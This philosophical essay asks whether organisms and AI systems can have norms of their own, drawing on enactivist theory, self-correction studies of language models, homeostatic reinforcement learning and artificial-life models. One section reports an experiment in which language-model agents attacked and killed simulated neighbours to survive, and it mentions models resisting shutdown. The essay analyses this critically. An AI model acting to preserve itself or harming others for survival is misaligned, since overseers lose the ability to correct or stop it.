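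A person's body provides reasons to speak and a shared world to check words against, but Birhane and McGann compare a language model to a video game that generates endless new landscape only when the player walks towards the edge. People also help one another repair a conversation. A study that Birhane and McGann cite found that somebody asks for clarification every 84 seconds on average, whereas they thought language models hardly ever did. This contrast is weaker now, because many assistants ask questions before they begin a long task.

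Their main example of precariousness is "algospeak", the substitute words that people use to get past automatic filters on social media. Users write "unalive" for "dead" because they badly want to discuss a subject that the platform suppresses. A prompt could lead a model to swap words, but Birhane and McGann doubt that it would do so spontaneously to keep a conversation going. They argue that if models were under such pressure, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

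Steering is worth looking for, and it is close to what the asymmetry condition requires, but it is poor evidence that a system has something at stake. A shop could train a chatbot to bring every conversation round to extended warranties, and the chatbot would steer persistently without being at any risk itself. Linguistic agency is also much more demanding than minimal agency, so Birhane and McGann could be right about language without settling whether a scaffold is the source of its interactions. They allow that engineers might build artificial linguistic agents, but they don't think fluent text could show that anyone had succeeded.

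### An alternative based on individual history

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. On their account, an agent is a system that things can be "up to". Its actions must depend on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact, which it can extend), and its environment, and must change these factors in turn. It must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with, as a capuchin monkey does when it learns to crack food open with a stone and then tries to crack open other things.

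Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this criterion to two systems from 2023. Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments, with four modules for searching the web, reading documentation, running code and controlling laboratory equipment. It fails the criterion because it couldn't add to these modules and started afresh after each experiment. The "generative agents" of Joon Sung Park and colleagues do better. These characters in a simulated town each had a record of their experiences, which they searched before acting and sometimes summarized. When the researchers prompted one character to organize a Valentine's Day party, she invited nine others, three of them invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think such characters could count as genuine agents within the simulation. They suggest combining this kind of memory with tools that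 are like Coscientist's but that the system could extend by itself. Current scaffolds that keep notes between tasks and write their own tools come close to this design.

The proposal explains well what a lasting memory adds, but memory isn't necessary for asymmetry, since a diver with amnesia can still dive. The proposal also excludes single-celled organisms, on the grounds that their reactions seem to depend entirely on the kind of organism they are and not on individual experience. This is doubtful for some of them. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds, contracts when tapped but gradually stops responding if the tapping continues.

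The requirement of new goals is harder to assess. The simulated party guests acquired plans that nobody had written for them individually, but the researchers had supplied the idea of the party and the characters' personalities. If any plan that a system works out from its instructions and experience counts as a new goal, many scaffolds already form new goals, but if a goal must matter to the system independently of those instructions, the guests probably don't have one.

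## How norms could arise from the need to keep existing

To meet the normativity condition, a cell must regulate its interactions by a standard of its own. Enactivists and organizational theorists derive this standard from the fact that a cell can cease to exist. Their argument has three steps:

1. A precarious system exists only as long as its own activity keeps it in existence.
2. Some of the things it does, and some of the conditions around it, therefore help to preserve it, while others help to destroy it.
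3. So there is something the system ought to do, by a standard that comes from its own organization and not from an observer.

The reasoning starts with Jonas's account of metabolism, which Weber and Varela used to argue that organisms have purposes of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues state the conclusion most directly, saying that an organism ought, for its own sake, to do what lets it continue existing, whatever it is actually doing. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno applied similar reasoning to the functions of an organism's parts.

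### Why Di Paolo adds adaptivity

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production (autopoiesis) alone isn't enough to produce norms. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, and a cell that will die in an hour still produces itself. Autopoiesis therefore distinguishes living cells from dead ones, but not living cells that are doing well from those that are doing badly. It also doesn't require a cell to respond to that difference.

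Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether it is drifting towards or away from the limits of its viability, and it acts to reverse a drift towards them. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive Approach*, describe later enactive ideas as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, and perhaps even departures from it.

### A cell with ten units of energy

Suppose a cell holds 10 units of energy, uses 2 an hour and takes in 1. Its store shrinks by 1 unit an hour, so it dies after 10 hours. Swimming to a richer spot takes almost no time and uses 3 units, but the cell then takes in 4 an hour, so its store grows by 2 an hour.

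The cell has to set off before the seventh hour ends, because by then it has only 3 units left and the trip would use them all. Between the seventh and tenth hours it is alive but can no longer save itself by swimming. Judged by autopoiesis alone, the cell has the same status throughout the 10 hours.

An adaptive cell might detect that its energy was falling and set off after 4 hours, with 6 units left. It would arrive with 3 units and be back at 10 after another 3.5 hours. Di Paolo divides an action like this into four phases: the system senses a negative tendency, activates a mechanism against it, reverses it, and then switches the mechanism off.

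A second cell might drift to the same spot on a current. It would end up with more energy than the first because it used none to get there. But its survival would be luck, since the current would have carried it there even if its energy had been rising.

A third cell might swim off every 4 hours regardless of its energy. It moves itself, and the movement happens to save it. This seems to satisfy the wording of the 2009 definition, under which a change is adaptive if it helps to maintain the system. It doesn't satisfy Di Paolo's definition, because the movement doesn't depend on the trend. If both swimming cells started in the richer spot, the adaptive one would stay and the other would leave after 4 hours. Di Paolo's definition therefore excludes many lucky side effects that the 2009 definition allows. It doesn't require the cell to know anything about death, since a molecule that became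 scarcer as energy fell could trigger the swimming.

### The same numbers with a battery

Suppose a robot has a battery that holds 10 units of energy. It uses 2 units an hour, and its solar panel supplies 1. Driving out of the shade uses 3 units and raises the supply to 4 an hour. If a programmer makes the robot monitor its battery and drive off after 4 hours, a graph of its energy will match the adaptive cell's exactly.

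When the cell runs out of energy, its pumps stop, its membrane decays and its contents disperse. Adding sugar the next day won't revive it, because the machinery that would have used the sugar has fallen apart. When the robot runs out of energy, it stops, but somebody can recharge it a month later. Barandiaran calls the robot a conservative structure, because it keeps its form without a supply of energy, and the cell a dissipative one, because it needs that supply to keep its form.

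When the cell runs out of energy, it ceases to exist. When the robot's battery runs flat, that is bad only for whatever somebody wanted the robot to do, so nothing has gone wrong if its owner has finished with it. Theorists in this tradition take this difference to prove that norms don't lie in behaviour, since the cell and the robot behave alike. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, says that artefacts get their functions from the people who design, use and repair them, but allows that an artefact might have an intrinsic function within a larger form of life made up of people and their technology.

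However, norms can't depend on the loss being permanent. Tardigrades, tiny animals that often live in moss, can dry out, almost completely stop metabolizing, and revive years later in water. They presumably have norms when active. Conversely, an engineer could fit the robot with an explosive that went off when the battery reached zero. The robot's existence would then depend on finding sunlight, but only because the engineer had arranged it that way.

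The cell uses energy to rebuild the parts that take in energy. The robot doesn't do this, with or without the explosive. So the comparison supports requiring both closure and precariousness, rather than the risk of destruction alone.

### A condition or an "ought"?

A critic can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because the example shows only that the cell must take in more energy if it is to survive, not that it ought to survive. A candle flame also exists only through its own activity and needs oxygen to continue, but we don't think it ought to stay alight.

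One reply is that organisms can fail in ways that other things can't. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) cites the anatomist Xavier Bichat, who noticed that rocks and planets don't get ill, and quotes the philosopher Georges Canguilhem that "life is not indifferent to the conditions in which it is possible".

These remarks distinguish a cell from a planet, but a flame is a harder case because it can go out. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that the norms for a flame and a cell have different origins, and organizational theorists can exclude the flame because it lacks closure of constraints. That criterion is reasonable, but constraints aren't part of the three-step argument, which as it stands implies that a flame has norms too.

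Whether the argument works also depends on how strong an "ought" it needs. Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge, who describes a natural norm as a level of performance adequate to fulfil a function, whatever anyone's attitude towards it. This kind of "ought" means only that the cell can succeed or fail by a standard that facts about the cell determine, and it gives us no reason to help the cell.

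A conditional norm is enough for this modest purpose, as long as the condition doesn't come from an observer. A stone should be heavy if it is to be a good paperweight, but only because somebody wants to use it as one. The cell's processes already keep it in existence, whatever anyone wants from it. If the cell is adaptive, whether energy is rising or falling also affects what it does.

The stronger claim, that survival matters *to* the cell, needs a separate argument, such as Jonas's disputed appeal to our own experience of being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues come close to this claim when they say that an interaction becomes "meaningful for the agent". But the normativity condition doesn't depend on this claim, because it requires only that the system generate its own norms.

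### How a living thing can malfunction

If staying alive were the only norm, every living organism would satisfy it, and no part could malfunction until the organism died. The organizational account of function has a related problem. If the heart's function is its contribution to keeping the body going, a heart that contributes nothing seems to have no function that it could fail to perform.

Other theories of function avoid the problem by taking the standard from outside the organism. On the selected-effects theory, a part malfunctions when it can't do what natural selection favoured it for. On the biostatistical theory, it malfunctions when it departs from what is typical for organisms of the same species, age and sex. Barandiaran reports several objections to these theories. One is that a new trait could help an organism even though it is rare and selection has not yet acted on it. Another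 is that neither an organism's ancestry nor the average for its species affects how its body works now.

Saborido, Moreno and Mossio tried to use regulation to explain how a part can have a function and still malfunction. When an animal is in danger, its nervous system shifts the body from rest to stress, and the heart pumps faster. A coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle, may be unable to widen enough for the faster flow. It still has a function because it does its job at rest, but it malfunctions because it can't adjust when the body shifts to stress.

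Barandiaran thinks this is too narrow. An artery that has lost flexibility and gradually harms the animal at rest wouldn't count as malfunctioning, and neither would a nervous system that failed to respond to danger. He partly blames the assumption that a part either functions or doesn't. Most regulation is gradual, as when hormone levels rise and fall, and a diagnosis such as an abnormally slow heartbeat makes sense only if functioning comes in degrees.

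His alternative divides the states of a living system into two regions. In the viable region, the system can continue indefinitely if conditions stay the same. In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless something changes. For each point in the precarious region, the normative field gives the smallest constant change that would prevent death. A part of the system functions properly when its effects go in the direction of that change.

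The cell that gains 1 unit an hour and spends 2 is in the precarious region however much energy it has. To survive, it must gain at least 1 more unit an hour. We can therefore judge its flagella by how they change the gain:

| What the flagella do | Gain per hour | Survival if the cell sets off at once | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it to the richer spot | 4 | Indefinite, if conditions last | Functional |
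| Take it to a slightly better spot | 1.5 | 14 hours | Subfunctional: right direction, but too little |
| Take it to a worse spot | 0.5 | 4 hours 40 minutes | Malfunctional |
| Fail to turn | 1 | 10 hours | Nonfunctional |

The cell is still alive when we make each of these judgements, so a part can fail before the cell dies. The standard is also a minimum rather than an ideal. The richer spot gives the cell 3 more units an hour than it had before, but the cell needs only 1 more.

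However, this method doesn't always identify the faulty part. The cell could also survive by using 1 unit an hour instead of 2. Barandiaran assesses one part at a time and treats the rest as given, although he accepts that a combination of changes could also save the organism. If the cell starves, we can blame the flagella for not raising the gain or the metabolism for not slowing down, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which was at fault.

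An organism can also go wrong when all its parts work. For example, a cell with working sensors and flagella might swim towards a molecule that resembles sugar but can't be digested. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* argues that mistakes are distinct from malfunctions. This fits the argument from precariousness well, because that argument applies norms to the whole organism. The cell has failed to feed itself even though none of its parts has failed.

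### Behaviour that doesn't serve survival

A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. In many octopus species, the mother stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. Biologists regard both stinging and brooding as purposeful, but they would look like failures if an animal's norms came only from its own need to keep existing.

For the bee, we could say that the colony is the individual whose existence is at stake. This won't work for the octopus, which doesn't live in a colony. The 2009 definition requires only that an action help maintain some of the agent's processes, but it is hard to see which of the mother's vital processes brooding maintains. A selected-effects theorist can explain brooding much more easily, by saying that mothers who guarded their eggs left more surviving offspring. The need to keep existing may therefore explain many of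 an animal's norms, but probably not all of them.

Another problem is that many human aims have little to do with survival. Someone who spends an evening on a chess problem is neither feeding nor endangering herself. One reply uses what Jonas called "needful freedom". As Barandiaran explains it, greater freedom brings more needs and a greater distance between a need and its satisfaction. A squirrel that buries nuts provides for a need months away, and perhaps chess develops abilities that will be useful years later. But if the delay can be as long as we like, almost any activity might eventually serve survival, and the claim becomes very hard to test. It also can't explain a hunger striker who refuses food until death.

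### Habits as what is at stake

A more promising reply, from Barandiaran and colleagues, is that norms can come from self-sustaining psychological and cultural forms of life as well as from vital needs. The main version of this idea is sensorimotor autonomy, in which a network of habits of perceiving and acting, rather than a metabolism, maintains itself. Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed it in the book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), and researchers have built computer models of self-maintaining habits.

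Regular practice keeps a violinist's fingers accurate and her ear sharp. These skills let her play in a quartet, and the weekly rehearsals keep her practising. If she gave up any of these activities, the others would probably decline. They sustain one another somewhat as the reactions in the protocell do.

This network gives her a standard that her metabolism doesn't. A flat note doesn't harm her body, but she hears it as wrong and moves her finger. The 2009 definition allows for this kind of case, since correcting a small imbalance can avert more direct threats. One flat note won't end her playing, but she would soon lose her place in the quartet if she never corrected her flat notes.

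The chess player fits the same pattern, but the hunger striker is harder to explain. We could say that eating would destroy her identity as a member of a political movement. Starving to death would end that identity too, though, so the need to preserve it can't fully explain why she refuses to eat. Perhaps she is trying to preserve the movement, which may outlive her. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a norm can originate outside an individual who then makes it her own, but such a norm doesn't come from her own need to keep existing, even in the extended sense.

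Another danger is that the criterion would exclude very little if every pattern that grows stronger with repetition had its own norms. Such patterns include nail-biting, rumours and tunes that get stuck in our heads. The 2009 definition imposes some limits. A tune that repeats in somebody's head fails because it isn't a network of interdependent processes, and a rumour may spread for years without regulating anything. The violinist's habits fit the definition much better, although a sceptic can still say that only her body is autonomous.

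Losing a network of habits is different from dying. Suppose a smoker's cravings, coffee breaks and conversations with other smokers all help to sustain one another. Giving up smoking is a failure by the standard of that network but an improvement by the standard of the smoker's body, and the smoker may be delighted to have quit. The 2009 definition has no rule for deciding which network's norms count as the agent's own when they conflict. The single cell doesn't raise this problem, because it has only its metabolism to maintain.

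## Whether trained AI systems have norms of their own

Barandiaran and Almendros give three reasons for concluding that language models fail the normativity condition. A model's standard of success comes from outside, because developers choose the loss function and the rewards. Nothing is at stake for the model, because it doesn't deteriorate when it performs badly. It also doesn't detect its own mistakes, so it may keep repeating a useless answer, although it can often find the mistake when asked.

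The first reason isn't enough by itself, since they also accept that an agent can make an outside norm its own. The second is stronger, because a model's weights are the same after ordinary use whether it answered a thousand questions correctly or wrongly. The third is a claim about what models can do, and newer models have weakened it considerably.

### A library that talks

If language models have no norms, something else must explain why so much of their writing looks purposeful. Barandiaran and Almendros trace this partly to the training text. People write recipes, letters and computer programs for a purpose, and the order of the words reflects it. A recipe tells the cook to heat the oven before putting the cake in, and a model trained on many recipes will usually keep to that order. They call such output "purpose-structured". They also call it "purpose-bound", because later training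 on examples and ratings keeps it within limits that people can interpret as serving a purpose.

Neither feature requires the model to have a purpose. On their account, a purpose guides an action from beginning to end, and the agent cares whether the action succeeds. A machine only carries out operations, whose purpose somebody else defines. Adding up a bill is an operation when a till does it and an action when a waiter does it. They use "task" for both.

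They therefore describe ChatGPT as an "interlocutor automaton". It is an automaton because it can carry out long sequences of operations unaided but can't define its own identity or norms. It is an interlocutor because it can take part in a conversation and connects its users with the writing in its training data. They call it a "library-that-talks". The user imagines the missing partner, much as we can imagine a conversation with an absent friend, except that the replies come from outside the user's mind.

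Learning to plan from people's words explains well how a model can write a sensible plan without caring whether anybody carries it out. It doesn't show that the model has no purposes, because people also learn to plan this way. Someone who learned to bake entirely from books can still want the cake to rise. The case against norms has to rest on how the model works now, regardless of how it got its skills.

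### Do models notice their own mistakes?

Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models never "realize" a mistake unless prompted. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested a similar claim by planting errors. If the user's message says that 1 + 1 makes 3, a model may point out the mistake and explain it. If Tsui puts the same wrong answer into the model's own reply, the model may stop without correcting it. Ignorance can't explain this failure, since the model can correct the error when it comes from the user.

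Tsui measures the gap like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases after the user's errors but only 20% after its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to 448 problems with flawed solutions that language models had produced.

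These results support Barandiaran and Almendros, but adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models often write such words on their own, and their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they recovered from their own errors more often than from the user's. Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after planted errors about 84% of the time with reasoning turned on and 12% with it off.

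Tsui traces the difference to training data. In five collections of ordinary example answers, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), earlier work had not formally explained why writing a token makes a model less able to detect that the token is wrong.

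Tests with planted errors don't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, though they may not have known enough to catch the rest. But reasoning models do correct some of their own mistakes unprompted, so the third claim is false as a general claim about language models. Barandiaran and Almendros partly concede this when they note that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models.

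### Detecting an error and being threatened by it

A system can detect errors that don't threaten it, as a spell checker does. It can also be in danger without detecting it, as when people breathe carbon monoxide, which they can't smell. An adaptive cell running out of energy is both in danger and sensitive to the danger.

When a reasoning model writes "Wait" and corrects a sum, it improves the answer but does nothing to maintain its ability to make corrections. That ability depends on the model's weights, which stay the same whether or not it corrects the sum. In this respect the model is like the spell checker, though far more capable, and unlike the violinist, whose correction of flat notes helps to sustain her playing.

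The normativity condition requires a system to regulate what it does, so the system needs some sensitivity to failure. But a model could find all its own mistakes and still have nothing to lose by making them. Several researchers have tried to build systems that do have something to lose.

### Giving a system needs

In most reinforcement learning, a developer decides which outcomes earn a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the state of an animal's body instead. Each internal variable, such as temperature or glucose, has a set point. The drive, D, measures how far the body's current state, H, is from its set points. If eating a meal changes that state by K, the reward is the reduction in drive:

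r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, and the drive is the distance from 10. If an animal has 4 units, a meal that provides 3 reduces the drive from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If it has 9 units, the same meal takes it to 12 and raises the drive from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximizing total reward is equivalent to minimizing total deviation from the set point, as long as later rewards and deviations count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, total reward depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. An animal that nearly starved, dropping from 4 units to 1 before rising to 10, would earn −3 + 9 = 6, the same as one that went straight from 4 to 10.

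The theory also explains how animals learn to counter a disturbance before it happens. In one experiment, animals received ethanol after a cue every day, and the ethanol lowered their body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent trained with Keramati and Gutkin's reward learned the same anticipatory response.

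Homeostatic reinforcement learning was developed to explain animals, but *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests using it for AI and autonomous robots too. The reward then depends on the system's own state, which seems to answer the complaint about external rewards, but somebody still has to choose the robot's set points. A mammal's temperature has to stay within a narrow range because its body stops working properly outside it. A programmer, however, can set a robot's battery target at 90%, at 10%, or at a level that ruins the battery, and the learning algorithm will pursue any of these equally well. So the formula doesn't give a system a norm, although it can describe one that the system already has.

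### Machines that can fall apart

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complain that AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask "whose goals?" They think an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal. Drawing on soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, they propose machines that regulate their internal states like organisms and might come to care about their own actions. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the idea as making a robot able to sense "peril to its own existence".

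The normativity condition doesn't require feelings, but sensing danger isn't enough to meet it. The robot with the explosive could sense that its battery was running low, but it still wouldn't rebuild any of its own parts.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) has a more useful notion of vulnerability, in which an agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition gets worse. A starving cell is vulnerable in this way because it has less and less energy to run the machinery that takes in food, while a robot that works perfectly until its battery is empty is not.

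Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a similar circle into an artificial neural network. The objects the network processes can affect the medium it computes with, so its decisions affect how it works. This helped it adapt when the correct labels for its data changed over time, and the advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

Such a network comes closer to having a stake than a spell checker or a reasoning model does, because its mistakes can impair it. But its better performance shows only that vulnerability can be useful. To have norms in the organizational sense, the network would also need processes that keep one another going. Its designers decided how objects would affect it, and the computer keeps running the program however badly the network performs.

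### Language models in a world with death

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in charge of simulated creatures that could die. The creatures lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and a food source provided 50. A creature that ran out of energy disappeared from the simulation. Creatures could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

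One experiment placed two creatures next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. A second version added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." Another experiment told a creature to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps, on a route through lethal poison. These are the percentages of trials in which each model did what the column describes:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in the "game" version | Shared energy, without the "game" sentence | Obeyed despite the poison |
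|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

When there was a safe route to the treasure, every model obeyed in all trials except GPT-4o-mini, which obeyed in half.

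Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts", although they later leave open whether the models have goals or are just matching patterns. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials in each condition. That would mean GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and one with it. If the sentence made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

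The behaviour also doesn't look like a single instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away when it was about to starve, but usually refused to enter the poison. Even the refusals are hard to interpret, because the prompt warned that a creature would die soon after stepping into the poison. A model that cared only about the treasure might have refused because it concluded that it couldn't get there alive.

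Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned to behave this way from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Their prompts gave no instruction to survive, but they did say "you die" when energy runs out, mention that one can "attack and kill" others, and ask for the creature's "thoughts and feelings". A model that continues this story plausibly will often produce a character who tries to live. The sentence about a game changed none of the rules, but GPT-4o responded to it by becoming less aggressive. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real instinct, but it can be explained at least as well by the model continuing a different kind of story.

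The researchers tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the models behaved similarly. The word "kill" alone was therefore probably not responsible for the attacks, but the prompt still described a struggle for survival. A better test would keep the rules and change the whole story, so that energy became "points" and dying became "leaving the board". If the attacks then stopped, the story would be the likely cause.

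The creatures' energy also has no effect on how well the model computes, so it can reason as well for a creature with 1 unit as for one with 300. Gathering energy does keep a creature in the simulation, where it can gather more, but this small loop exists only because the researchers wrote a rule that removes creatures with no energy. Experiments in which models resist being shut down need the same caution, because acting to survive doesn't show that a model has something at stake.

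### Could training do the work of precariousness?

Someone who thinks AI systems have norms of their own could argue that the norms come from training instead. Training keeps and strengthens whatever lowered the loss or earned a reward, so many features of a trained model are there because of what they did. On the selected-effects theory, that might give them functions. If training produced a circuit that detects arithmetic mistakes, the circuit would malfunction whenever it missed one, even if nobody cared about the mistake.

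Self-correction is a good example. Suppose a model in training writes "Wait", fixes a mistake and gets the right answer. The reward it receives makes it more likely to write "Wait" again. The tendency grows stronger with successful use, rather like the violinist's habits.

Organizational theorists can reply that this explains where the tendency came from but not why failing would be bad for the model. Natural selection explains why bacteria have sugar sensors, but a bacterium needs sugar because of how its metabolism works now. If a bacterium came together by chance, with no ancestors, it would still starve without food. A trained model has a history of selection but no such present need. Once training ends, missing a mistake doesn't weaken the circuit or endanger anything that supports it.

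Even during training, the tendency to write "Wait" grows stronger only because the developers' test marks the final answer as correct. If the developers rewarded wrong answers instead, the same algorithm would strengthen the opposite tendency. By contrast, no change in a bacterium's surroundings could make starvation good for it.

The comparison with natural selection is also loose. Natural selection works on a population whose members live or die, whereas training usually makes small changes to one set of weights. A wrong answer changes the model but doesn't eliminate it. Developers do choose among finished models and retire those that perform badly, but carmakers do the same with cars, and we don't think this gives a car norms of its own.

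This reply is convincing if a norm has to depend on what the system needs now, but selected-effects theorists deny that it does, and the brooding octopus supports their view. If selection can give her a norm that self-maintenance can't, organizational theorists can't dismiss the products of training just because selection produced them. They can say that the octopus also has a body to maintain, whereas a trained model would have only selected functions. Parts of the model could then work well or badly by the standard of what training selected them for, but the model would still fail the normativity condition because that standard doesn't come from any need the model has to keep existing.

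## Attempts to build minimal agents in software and chemistry

Trained AI systems behave impressively but have little or nothing of their own to maintain. Researchers in artificial life, which studies life by building lifelike systems, have often started instead with something simple that keeps itself going and then seen how much behaviour it can support. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, compared this to using AI to test theories of the mind: if theories disagree about what makes something alive, building it is a way to find out which is right.

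A demonstration of minimal agency proves less if the builder directly built in the property it was supposed to demonstrate. Masumori and Ikegami's simulated creatures "died" only because a rule removed any creature with no energy. So for each system we need to know what it produces itself and what its builder supplied.

### A wall that mends itself

Beer points out in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that scientists usually define life by listing either its ingredients or its typical characteristics, such as growth and metabolism. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe instead proposed a form of organization, autopoiesis, and in 1974 they published a computer model to show that this organization could arise from simple parts.

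The model is a grid on which three kinds of particle move about at random: substrate, catalyst and link. It has three reactions:

- Production: catalyst + 2 substrate → catalyst + link
- Bonding: a link joins another link, or the end of a chain of links
- Decay: link → 2 substrate

A link can bond with at most two others, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. The ring is a membrane that lets substrate, the raw material, pass through but keeps the links and the catalyst together because they can't cross it.

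Links in the membrane also decay, leaving gaps. The catalyst keeps making new links inside the membrane, and eventually one drifts into the gap and bonds with both ends, so the membrane lasts much longer than any link in it.

More than twenty years later, Barry McMullin tried to rebuild the program from its published description. McMullin (1997) found significant discrepancies between the paper's algorithm and its reported results. McMullin and Varela (1997) traced these to a fourth interaction that the paper had never mentioned, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. They found it in unpublished source code for an early version of the model.

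This rule stops a free link from bonding while it is next to an intact stretch of chain, so links in the cramped space inside the membrane stay free until they reach a gap. Without the rule, new links inside the membrane soon bond with one another into short chains that can't move, and no free link remains to fill the next gap.

McMullin and Varela concluded that researchers should publish their code. The discovery also showed that production, bonding and decay aren't enough for a self-repairing membrane, at least in this simulated chemistry, though people had cited the model for two decades as proof that these three simple reactions were. The missing rule is the kind a programmer might add to make repairs work. This doesn't refute the theory, since real membrane molecules also have special properties without which cells would fall apart.

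A more basic problem is that no reaction produces the catalyst and it never decays. If we removed the membrane, the catalyst would go on making links and could form a new membrane the way it formed the first. The membrane keeps free links nearby and the free links mend the membrane, so there is a real loop between them, but the catalyst, the most important constraint in the system, is outside it. In a later model by Naoaki Ono and Takashi Ikegami (2000), catalysts also decay and have to make more of themselves, which is closer to the protocell with its three reactions.

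Neither the original model nor its corrected version does anything we could call behaviour. The membrane's permeability is fixed, and the unit does not adjust when substrate becomes scarce.

### A glider and everything that can happen to it

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is simpler still. Each cell of a grid is on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five on cells that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The cells stay in place, and the pattern persists while the cells that make it up change, somewhat as Jonas said of an organism and its matter.

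Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, treats the glider as a simple self-producing system. The states of its cells determine their next states, which recreate the arrangement needed for the following step. Beer counts the surrounding "off" cells, which serve as the glider's boundary, as part of the glider because it would break up if some of them were on.

A glider is so small that Beer could work out how every possible arrangement of its immediate surroundings would affect it. It has 24 neighbouring cells, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, such arrangements. As it travels, it alternates between two basic forms, a wedge and a rocket. The wedge survives 72,440 of the arrangements (0.43%) and the rocket survives 22,496 (0.13%), while the rest destroy the glider.

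The survivable cases fall into six classes by their effect on the glider. Two have no effect, and the other four change its state, with some also turning it round. The outcome depends on the glider as well as its surroundings, because a pattern of neighbours that only redirects a wedge may destroy a rocket.

These figures cover one step. If the experimenter sets up the neighbouring cells once and then lets them follow the rules too, only 4,458 of the wedge's 72,440 survivable cases still contain the glider after two steps, and 2,241 after more than ten.

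Beer argues that the glider's organization divides its surroundings into "good" and "bad" ones, and that this division exists only because the glider does. He also uses the model to dispute Di Paolo's claim that norms require adaptivity as well as self-production. He argues that the surroundings the glider can survive leave it in different states, some more robust than others, and that these differences already amount to different valuations of its situation, without any extra process.

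This doesn't answer Di Paolo's point, because an adaptive system acts against a drift towards its limits. A glider's wedge form is about three times as robust as its rocket form, but the glider keeps alternating between the two even when its surroundings become dangerous. When a disturbance does turn it, the turn may well take it into something worse. Beer has shown that some states are safer for a glider than others, but not that its reactions tend to lead to the safer ones.

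The glider is better evidence about individuality. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) maps the glider's full network of 352 processes and the 5,912 dependencies between them. Of these, 32 processes depend on others but enable none, so they are outside the closed network, like process E in the five-process example. They correspond to "waste", cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves. Beer and colleagues worked out from the network alone which surroundings the glider would survive. The limits of its survival therefore follow from its organization, as the 2009 definition requires, whereas in most models the programmer declares a cell dead when some quantity gets too low. Beer and colleagues believe that nobody had derived such limits for any individual before.

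Beer and colleagues add two qualifications. First, a glider's fate depends partly on cells one layer beyond its neighbours, which can't affect it until the next step, so it can't respond to the limits themselves. Second, an observer still has to decide what counts as the glider's end. Beer and colleagues count any disruption as fatal, but they could have counted a glider as surviving if it re-formed immediately, which would move the limits.

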